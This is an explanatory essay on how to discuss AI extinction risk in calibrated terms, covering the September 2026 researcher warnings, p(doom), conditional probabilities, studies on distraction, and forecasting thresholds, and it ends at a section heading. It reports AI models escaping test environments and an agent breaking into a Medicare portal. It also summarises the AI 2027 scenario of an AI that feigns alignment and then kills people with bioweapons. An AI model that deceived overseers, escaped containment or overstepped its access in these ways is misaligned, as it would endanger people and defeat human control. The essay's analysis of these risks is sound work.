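# How to discuss AI risk in calibrated terms rather than as general catastrophe

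## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm on very different scales. A chatbot can give one person bad medical advice, and some of the people who build the most advanced systems think a later system could kill everyone. Experts have disagreed for years about how likely the worst outcomes are. They also disagree about how to talk about them. That second dispute had mostly stayed among specialists until September 2026, when it reached a very large audience.

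### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic. In the thread, quoted in Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, he accused both companies of racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the most capable people at nearly everything. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (TechSpot, 2026), though he rated the risk from current models as low.

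Coxon's post passed 150 million views in two days, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026). Hubinger's post, the one that gave a number, passed 10 million, according to GDN Online.

Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The Republican leaders of the House showed no hurry, and President Donald Trump said he did not share the worry, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* quotes Republican senator Ted Cruz calling the risk "scary as hell" and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology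 officer, dismissing the alarm as a "doom loop". The press was also divided. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* called it reckless not to take the researchers seriously, while Forlini objected that Coxon had offered no proof or specific examples.

### Why this is a question of method

Readers who saw Hubinger's figure that week had little basis for deciding whether to believe it. He named an outcome and a period, which is more than most such figures include, and said he was worried about an AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. But he did not explain how such a system would wipe people out, as GDN Online noted, and he gave no evidence for 10% rather than 1% or 50%.

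The outcome being discussed also changed as the story spread. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* set Hubinger's number beside one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These are three different events. Millions of people therefore heard a probability without a settled account of which event it referred to, what would cause that event, or why anyone should believe the estimate. Coxon did discuss possible paths to extinction in a long interview two days later, reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), but it was the short posts that had spread.

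Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" and in the same passage urged members of Congress to take note of them. But if nobody can appraise a claim, legislators have no way to decide how much to spend in response or what to forbid.

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), Lichtenberg compared Coxon's post, which drew 150 million views, with earlier resignations that made much the same argument. Jan Leike's, from OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, from Anthropic in February 2026, drew about one million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, because the American public had since turned against data centres. He also draws on what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they encounter it. A cascade can spread a true claim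 as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe Coxon more or less than Sharma.

Motive is also a poor guide to the risk, although much of the argument was about it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some observers suspected marketing. Coxon answered in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. This is decent evidence that he meant what he wrote. But people can be sincere and badly wrong about a probability, and a company that would profit from exaggeration may still be describing a real danger.

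### How extinction became a number

The shorthand for such estimates, p(doom), seems to go back to a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, an online forum where people discussed reasoning and, increasingly, AI. For over a decade it was half-joking jargon among the forum's readers and some AI researchers, who could assume that the person they were talking to knew the background arguments. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public about AI. In May of that year the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did hundreds of other researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.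 The statement contained no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would happen, so people who feared quite different things could sign it, but it is hard to test. After 2023 journalists began asking anyone prominent in AI for a p(doom), and the answers circulated as lists of names and percentages.

The 2023 statement is a clear case of catastrophe framing, which means presenting AI risk mainly as the prospect of mass death, extinction or lost human control, without separating the ways harm could come about. A technical paper on whether a chatbot could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus is also about mass death, but it falls outside the term because it examines one specific way that could happen. Describing a claim as catastrophe framing does not imply that it is false.

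### What the terms mean

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A pandemic that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt, but permanent rule by machines that no one could overrule would qualify even if everyone lived in comfort.

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and people usually state it without a fixed definition or date. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gathered several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks any figure is a wild guess but considers doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people who give such numbers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The estimates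 therefore differ partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions, and it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone how much each contributes. One person can also give several figures that could each be reported as their p(doom). In 2023 Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, and the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%.

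Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten unrelated companies a 10% chance of going bankrupt within a year. If she is well calibrated, about one should go bankrupt. Ten forecasts are a weak test, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see no bankruptcies about 35% of the time. Four or more bankruptcies would be good reason to think her figures too low, because a well-calibrated forecaster would see that many in only about one in eighty such sets. Several hundred forecasts would test her calibration fairly precisely.

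The result of a single forecast therefore cannot show that it was calibrated. If everyone is alive in 2036, that will match what LeCun expected, and also the outcome that Hubinger's figure implied was likelier, unless he meant something far above 10%. If everyone is dead, nobody will be able to check either forecast. Readers have to judge claims of this kind by what went into the estimate, and the remaining terms cover the main inputs.

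A harm mechanism is the chain of events by which an AI system, or a person using one, would cause a specific harm. Axios describes two families of mechanisms, people turning powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it, but each is too broad to examine. A mechanism in the first family might begin when someone with little training asks a model for help making a pathogen. The model supplies know-how the person could not have found elsewhere, the person makes the pathogen in a laboratory and releases it, and health services fail to contain it. A biologist or public health official can have an informed opinion about each of these steps.

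The conditional probability of an event is its probability given that another event has happened. Much apparent disagreement about AI comes from comparing conditional figures with unconditional ones. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at the British government's AI Security Institute, gave a p(doom) of 50%, on the condition that someone creates superintelligence. Hubinger's figure has no such condition, and covers the futures in which nobody manages to build it within the decade. In symbols, with C for the catastrophe and S for the arrival of superintelligence in the period:

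P(C) = P(S) × P(C given S) + P(not S) × P(C given not S)

Two people could both accept Irving's 50% chance of catastrophe if superintelligence is built, while one thinks superintelligence is 20% likely by 2036 and the other thinks it is 80% likely. Assuming any resulting catastrophe would also happen by 2036 and less capable systems add no risk, the first person's overall estimate is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, and the second's is 40%. They agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be, so arguing about that would not resolve their disagreement.

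An estimate usually starts from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems, as Huamani recounts in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). A forecaster estimating the chance of another such escape can start with those cases and the number of comparable tests the companies ran. Human extinction offers no such starting point, because it has never happened and no one would be alive to record it if it had. Forecasters can turn to related classes of events, such as the extinction of other species or the record of earlier dangerous technologies, but these give very different answers. Choosing between them is a matter of judgement, and forecasters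 should show readers which choice they made.

### How bad, how likely, how well known

Alarm conflates three things that vary independently: how bad an outcome would be, how likely it is, and how well anyone knows either. A wrong answer from a chatbot usually does little harm, but some user will almost certainly get one today, and researchers can measure the rate. An asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs would be about as bad as anything can be, but it is extremely unlikely in any given century, and astronomers are fairly confident of this because they can track objects of that size. Extinction caused by AI would be at least as bad, but estimates of its probability range from nearly zero to nearly one, and the evidence for any particular figure is thin.

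The most common mistake is to judge how likely an outcome is by how bad it would be. The thought of everyone dying is so disturbing that a listener may hardly notice whether the speaker put the probability at 10% or 0.1%, though one figure is a hundred times the other. The opposite mistake is to treat an outcome as minor because it is unlikely. With about eight billion people alive, even a 0.1% chance of everyone dying corresponds to an expected loss of eight million lives.

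Confusion between the second quantity and the third did more of the damage in September. Confidence is how strong the evidence behind an estimate is, and a speaker has to state it separately from the probability. A fair ten-sided die has a 10% chance of landing on seven, and further study will not change that. A researcher who says 10% about extinction may be much less sure of the figure. Axios observed that inside a laboratory the figure can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology", while people outside hear it as they would hear it from an aircraft maker's head of safety just before take-off. Hinton, who has given 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who produces such numbers is "just making a wild guess". He was reporting a probability and, separately, very low confidence in it, but people tend to repeat the probability without the confidence. A wild guess of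 10% does not justify treating the risk as zero, since ignorance is no more reason to choose a low figure than a high one. Low confidence does mean that the estimate should change a lot when good evidence arrives.

A warning of catastrophe can be as well calibrated as a weather forecast. In February 2025 NASA announced that a newly found asteroid, 2024 YR4, large enough to devastate a city, had a 3.1% chance of striking the Earth on 22 December 2032. Within about a week, further observations had brought the figure close to zero. The first announcement was frightening but sound, because NASA specified the event and the day, based the probability on measurements that other astronomers could check, and revised it as new measurements came in. No theory predicts the effects of AI as reliably as orbital mechanics predicts an asteroid's path, so people who warn about AI have to explain more of their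 reasoning to earn the same trust, and will often have to give a much wider range of probabilities.

Claims about AI risk, including reassuring ones, should be judged by how well they are supported, not by how frightening they sound. When Trump said he had no concerns and Michael spoke of a doom loop, they too were making claims about how likely a disaster is. Michael did name things he expected to reduce the harm, including the free market and cooperation between industry and government, but he did not estimate how much they would reduce it.

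## Does talk of catastrophe distort the debate?

Critics of catastrophe framing say that it draws attention away from the harm AI does now, advertises AI products, frightens people into giving up, and rests on stories nobody has argued through. Each complaint needs different evidence. None of them shows that the risk is small, since a warning can be true and still distract people, or false and do no harm.

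Some of the critics still consider AI dangerous. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, told Fox Business in October that AI will cost lives and that the companies cannot be left to police themselves (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker grants that the dangers of AI are real. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had challenged him to a public debate, and the two continued the argument by open letter through the autumn. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, lists three things they agreed on by the end: AI is dangerous, governments should regulate it, and governments should not ban it.

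### Does it crowd out present harms?

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to distract from harms that AI already causes. She finds the timing suspicious because the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX spoke up about the risk just as Americans were organising against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

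In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, published three years earlier, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers described how the distraction would work. They argue that a government passes only so many laws in a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. They also argue that a rule written for one danger can make another worse. A ban on releasing models openly might keep a future rogue system off the internet, but it could also protect monopolies and make today's systems harder to inspect.

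In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of catastrophe distorts public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned each person to read either nothing or five headlines with opening lines on one topic, which was AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the writing style the same across groups.

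Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this "capability" question mixed up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three questions. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines.

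| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
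| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, since anyone who runs dozens of tests will get some low values by luck. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

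The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential disaster. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven measurements rose instead, though only the rise in Study 1 was statistically significant. This modestly supports a common reply to the charge of distraction, that worries about AI tend to rise together.

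The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. People who had read about extinction rated immediate harms as less significant, as we would expect if talk of catastrophe were a distraction. In Study 2 each participant rated one statement chosen at random. Study 3 had more participants, each of whom rated every statement, and the fall did not recur. Judging by its unadjusted P value of 0.45, the Study 3 result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect on this one measure therefore remains possible, and the article's title slightly overstates its results. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense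 of alertness to present ones.

Participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harm would mean the end of humanity. A ten-point scale may be too narrow to show the difference.

These experiments cannot show how talk of extinction affects news coverage, funding or legislation. They compare people who read about extinction with people who read nothing, but in a newspaper a story about extinction may replace one about a biased hiring system. We also cannot infer the effect of weeks of coverage like that of September 2026 from the effect of five headlines in 2024.

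The limited evidence on institutions comes mostly from 2023, when extinction first became front-page news. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt at length with discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, $1.33 million over three years, after giving it $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms. By contrast, three of the four discussions of risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit concerned extreme dangers, though the organisers said that other international bodies were already handling bias and misinformation. This evidence is weak, because foundations plan grants months ahead and nobody knows what they or the White House would have done if no one had mentioned extinction.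 But it counts against the stronger versions of the charge, as does the opposition to data centres that Lennard describes, which grew during three years of extinction talk.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had once argued that talk of extreme AI risks distracts from present harms, said publicly in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought the argument was wrong about policy as well as public opinion, because campaigners on present harms and on extreme risks had benefited from each other's work even though they seldom cooperated.

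A different complaint concerns priorities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject what they call technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will sweep away every human and organisational obstacle to its effects. They want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and say the most neglected is resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) makes the point more sharply about computer security. After an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare portal, Korman argued that this danger was mundane and that the laboratories' preoccupation with a "machine god" makes such dangers worse. On this view, people who picture only an all-powerful AI will neglect ordinary defences that would help against weaker ones too. This claim is about particular budgets and engineering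 decisions, so someone could in principle check it.

Even proof that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from other problems would not settle the argument. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) points out that the complaint about resources "begs the question", because whether money spent on extreme risks is wasted depends on how serious those risks are. The two sides therefore need to argue about the risk itself, since someone who puts extinction at one in ten will want it to take attention from almost everything else, while someone who puts it at one in ten million will resent any coverage.

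### Does it sell the product?

The charge of hype can mean either that the companies do not believe their own warnings or that the warnings make them richer whatever anyone believes. Much of the argument in September went wrong because one side was discussing the companies' motives and the other was discussing the effect of the warnings.

The evidence favours the view that the people giving the warnings are sincere. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, shows that Dario Amodei was discussing the danger from superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In a 2017 interview, while working at OpenAI, Amodei worried that competing developers would neglect safety. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Hinton and Bengio were not speaking for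 any AI company when they gave their warnings. Marcus, despite his scorn, also accepts that people inside the companies believe what they say.

Corporate statements about AI risk can still be self-serving, because a company whose researchers are sincerely afraid can choose to publicize their fear when doing so helps the business. But anyone who alleges a plot has to explain why the people involved held the same views years before they had anything to sell.

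Marcus's own objection is to the effects of such talk. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he writes that a decade of it has made the leading companies "wealthier and more powerful", and that venture capitalists invest billions more each time someone says AI will kill us all. Alexander's evidence of sincerity does not answer this objection. It even supports Marcus slightly, because fear of the technology helped create two of its leading developers. Amodei worried about superintelligence, joined OpenAI to work on safety, and later helped found Anthropic. OpenAI began in 2015 with backers, including Elon Musk, who had warned about the danger and wanted a more responsible group to reach advanced AI first.

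It is harder to say whether fear also attracts investors. Investment grew during the decade of warnings, but AI models also became more capable and gained more paying users, which would have attracted capital anyway. Researchers could test this properly by comparing the funding and share prices of AI companies with those of other technology companies just after prominent warnings, or by showing investors or business customers the same product with and without a statement that its makers fear it. The closest evidence so far is Lennard's remark that AI shares fell during the September warnings, the opposite of what we would expect if fear attracted investors. But a few days of trading are weak evidence, and Anthropic, where the alarm began, had no listed shares.

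Warnings about AI also bring demands for regulation, which is unexpected if the warnings are advertising. The usual reply is that large companies like rules that only large companies can afford to follow. That may be true of some bills and not others, so it is necessary to check who would bear the costs of a particular bill and whether the companies lobbied for or against it. Vested interests are active on both sides. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) reports that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the attacks on people who warn about AI, but concedes that many well-funded groups also promote the warnings.

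The science writer Philip Ball makes a subtler version of the charge in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026). He argues that the industry has set the terms of debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men who make things nobody else can understand, so journalists assume that the people who build AI must know best whether it will kill everyone. Marcus agrees that technical skill does not make someone an expert on how the world works. This is a fair reason to assess the parts of a warning separately. Hubinger is well placed to know whether Anthropic can control its models, but a forecast of extinction also depends on epidemics and war, and he has no special knowledge of those. Ball also says that the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" and not the probabilities, but showing where a belief came from and whom it suits does not show that it is false.

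### Does it make people give up?

In his September letter Pinker warned that "doomerism may be counterproductive", an argument he has made for years. In a 2018 essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he wrote that "moaning that we're doomed" would not make the world safer. He reasons in the book that if humanity is finished anyway, nobody has a reason to make sacrifices to reduce the danger. The one piece of data he offers is a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most of the respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that, with such a bleak future, people should concentrate on taking care of themselves and their loved ones. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* quotes and disputes this passage.

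The survey is weak evidence for a claim about AI. It asked about threats to humanity in general, a decade before most people had used a chatbot. It recorded two opinions at the same time, so it cannot show that one caused the other, and people who are generally gloomy may simply have agreed with both. People can also agree that they should look after their family without giving up on the world. In the same survey, nearly four in five respondents agreed that humanity must transform its way of life to create a better future, which suggests that most of them were not fatalists.

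People who take the warnings most seriously often become more active. Hinton left Google, Bengio turned to campaigning, and Paul Christiano left OpenAI to found a research non-profit. These examples are unrepresentative, though, because people who despaired and did nothing have left no public record.

Panic leads to too much action rather than too little, so a critic who alleges both failures should say which groups are prone to each. The calls in Congress in September for a pause came quickly after the warnings, but speed alone doesn't show that they were panicked. Whether they were a sensible response depends on the size of the risk and the quality of the bills.

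A good test would randomly assign people to read different warnings, or none, and check weeks later whether they had written to a representative, given money, changed their career plans or stopped following the news. Hoes and Gilardi asked whether participants would sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to behaviour than a rating is, but their article reports only the results on distraction. Other researchers have tested particular messages about AI risk, and the wording of a warning may matter more than its subject. A warning that names something people can do gives them less reason to despair than one that says only that everyone will die.

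### Does anyone argue the steps?

Marcus asks readers to suppose that machines are superintelligent, want to take over, and cannot be unplugged. Someone who predicts extinction must still explain how every human would then die, and he says he has never seen anyone do it with "nuance and sophistication". The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he finds its explanation weak.

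Richards and colleagues make the same objection in more detail. They say that when one species has driven another extinct, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by changing the environment. AI does not compete with people for resources, because it depends on them for electricity and chips, and would do so until mines, power stations, factories and shipping all ran without human labour. It cannot hunt people unless somebody gives it control of weapons of mass destruction. And people decide how many data centres to build. Each of these is a "checkpoint" at which humans could see the danger coming and intervene.

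*AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025, gives one detailed answer. In it, an AI seems to be safely aligned, so people let it cure diseases and build an automated economy. They pass every checkpoint willingly because things are going so well. Once the AI no longer needs people, it secretly infects nearly everyone with a dozen biological weapons, triggers these with a chemical spray that kills most people within hours, and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker opens his last letter, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), by quoting the scenario as an example of what he rejects. The scenario is lurid, but its steps are specific, so a virologist can say whether a pathogen could infect nearly everyone unnoticed, and an engineer can say how soon factories could run themselves. That makes it open to criticism in a way that a bare forecast of extinction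 is not, although the detail does not make the story more likely.

Pinker and Alexander spent much of their exchange on a prior question, whether superintelligence is a coherent idea. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that each generation of GPT models has been more capable than the last and that nobody has a good argument for why progress should stop just short of human ability. In 2022 the two disagreed about whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, and Alexander was right that they would. Pinker's doubts about what AI will be able to do therefore deserve less weight. But Alexander's argument supports only the claim that machines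 will become cleverer than people. It doesn't settle whether such machines would want to kill everyone, or whether they could. Pinker's point about experiment bears on whether they could, since an AI designing a weapon might still have to wait for laboratory results.

So some people do argue the steps, but the warnings that most people see leave them out. The one-sentence statement of 2023 and the September posts included none. A short post cannot contain a whole argument, but its author can name the danger they have in mind and link to the rest.

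Reassurances often have the same gap. Pinker calls most of the extinction scenarios "preposterous", starting with the thought experiment of an AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. Refuting the silliest scenario doesn't refute the others. A critic who thinks extinction is impossible should say which step toward it would fail, as Richards and colleagues do.

### "Doomer" and "science fiction"

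People who warn about AI complain in turn that critics use labels to avoid the argument. "Doomer" is the most common such label. Some people use it only for those who think an AI catastrophe is at least 80% likely. Others apply it to anyone who thinks a 5% chance is worth worrying about, or to a circle of researchers around Yudkowsky. Marcus calls Coxon "a card-carrying member of that party", which treats a forecast as membership in a group. A person who changes the forecast then has to leave the group, and opponents can dismiss everyone in it together. Critics reply that they need some word for a well-funded movement that has never settled on a name for itself. That is reasonable, but "people who think extinction is likely this century" is only a little longer and makes clear what the disagreement is about.

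The label "science fiction" has the same defect. The lawyer Matthew Butterick, in *Big AI to humanity* (2026), complains that media predictions remain "rooted in sci-fi scenarios" that serve as a vessel for fear and suggest no realistic policy. One of his examples imagines AIs that hack their way out of containment and design a virus, but he says the hacking is already happening. The label therefore covers one event that has occurred and another that has not, without helping readers tell them apart. The linguist Emily Bender makes a better argument about fiction in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She observes that talk of thinking machines draws on what audiences know from novels and films, so a vague warning can seem vivid because listeners supply the missing parts from memory. This is a reason to ask for the missing parts, though they may still be true.

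Both sides call each other names. Alexander objects that Pinker has written, or passed on, claims that people fear AI because they are male, are paranoid or live unconventionally. Pinker denies making personal attacks, and Alexander calls Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Some people who warn about AI call their critics "risk deniers". A reader can delete all of these words and see what argument is left.

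### A verdict on each charge

The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from other AI harms is mostly wrong about public opinion. It remains unproven for newsrooms, funders and legislatures, though the little available evidence leans against it. Anyone who makes the claim should name the story, grant or bill that was passed over because of such talk.

Some researchers and executives put their views on AI risk on record before they had companies to promote, so the accusation that they are hyping the danger in bad faith fails. Critics of hype are partly right about the consequences, since fear of AI helped to create OpenAI and Anthropic, but nobody has shown that warnings attract investors.

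The claim that talk of catastrophe makes people fatalistic is a guess. It may be true of some people and some messages, but the data cited for it are not about AI and do not show cause and effect.

The charge that speakers leave out steps in their argument is the best supported of the four, and the only one that bears directly on whether to believe a warning. It applies to most short public statements about extinction and to many dismissals of them, but not to the longer arguments behind them. It is also the easiest to answer, because speakers can supply the missing steps.

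## Turning "AI risk" into a claim that could be right or wrong

Before anyone can supply the missing steps in a warning, they have to decide which event those steps lead to. In September Axios reported that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade. Someone who puts the chance at one in a billion can accept that statement as readily as someone who puts it at one in two, and nothing that happens by 2036 could prove the statement wrong.

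The word "risk" makes this vagueness easy. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists four meanings in use: an unwanted event, the cause of one, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. Someone who calls AI a greater risk than nuclear war could mean that an AI disaster is more likely, or that it is less likely but has a higher expected toll.

To make a worry definite, a speaker has to fix five things:

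1. the outcome, with a threshold for how bad it has to be
2. the part that AI plays in causing it
3. the date by which it happens
4. the conditions the speaker is assuming
5. the comparison, meaning whether the figure is the total risk or only the risk that AI adds

Some people worry that AI will help terrorists cause a pandemic. A definite version of this claim is that, before the end of 2035, attackers deliberately release a pathogen that they used an AI model to design or produce, and it kills at least a million people within two years. A forecaster might assume that AI companies keep their current safeguards. She would then say whether her figure is the chance of this happening or how much the existence of such models raises the chance of a deliberate pandemic on that scale.

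A 2026 survey shows how much these choices matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. One question was how likely it is that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table shows the median expert's answers, with the ratio and difference calculated from them.

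| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Ratio, rapid to slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Difference in percentage points | 0.92 | 4 | 8 |

### The outcome and its threshold

The same experts gave a median 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. For the catastrophe in the table, which would kill more than 800 million people, the experts' medians by 2050 are 1% and 5%. A campaigner and a sceptic could both cite these experts truthfully, one to say that an AI disaster is more likely than not and the other to say that it is very unlikely, because "disaster" could mean either event.

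An either/or threshold needs care, because the condition that is easier to meet may account for most of the probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. It counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. LEAP paired the same sum with 50 deaths. Taken literally, the first pairing equates a death with $100,000 of damage and the second with $2 billion. Neither team meant to put a price on life, but a respondent could easily have thought only about money, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge.

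Journalists tend to leave out the monetary threshold when they summarise such results. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens by giving a one in five chance that, within five years, AI will acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do mass harm "that could kill millions". This figure appears to come from the experts' 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities, which would also count an AI failure that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. The sentence also omits the experts' assumption that governments and companies add no new protections.

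Words such as "severe" and "catastrophic" need a stated threshold because their definitions vary widely. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Google DeepMind used the same phrase in a safety argument without defining it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers therefore had to choose their own threshold of more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or over $1 billion in losses. They also looked at New York's RAISE Act, which classes a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or severely injures more than 50 people. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) reserves "globally catastrophic" for at least 500 million deaths.

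The most common error of this kind is treating "catastrophe" as if it meant "extinction". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. A writer who reported the chance of catastrophe as the chance of extinction would overstate the risk of extinction by a factor of about four to six.

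A precise definition can also leave out part of what people fear. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, an earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute, defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that leaves the world with a tiny economy or fewer than a million people for at least a million years. One reader objected that a typical AI takeover would not qualify, since he expected the economy to boom and the machines to keep some humans alive. The researchers had wanted to include a permanent dystopia but could not find satisfactory criteria for one. A forecaster with this problem can use the narrower definition and say what it leaves out.

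When no measurement can settle whether something has happened, the forecaster can name people to decide. For its question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), LEAP asked whether more than half of its panellists would one day agree that AGI exists. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out the test they would apply. A commercial system must outperform a worker at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

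### The part AI plays

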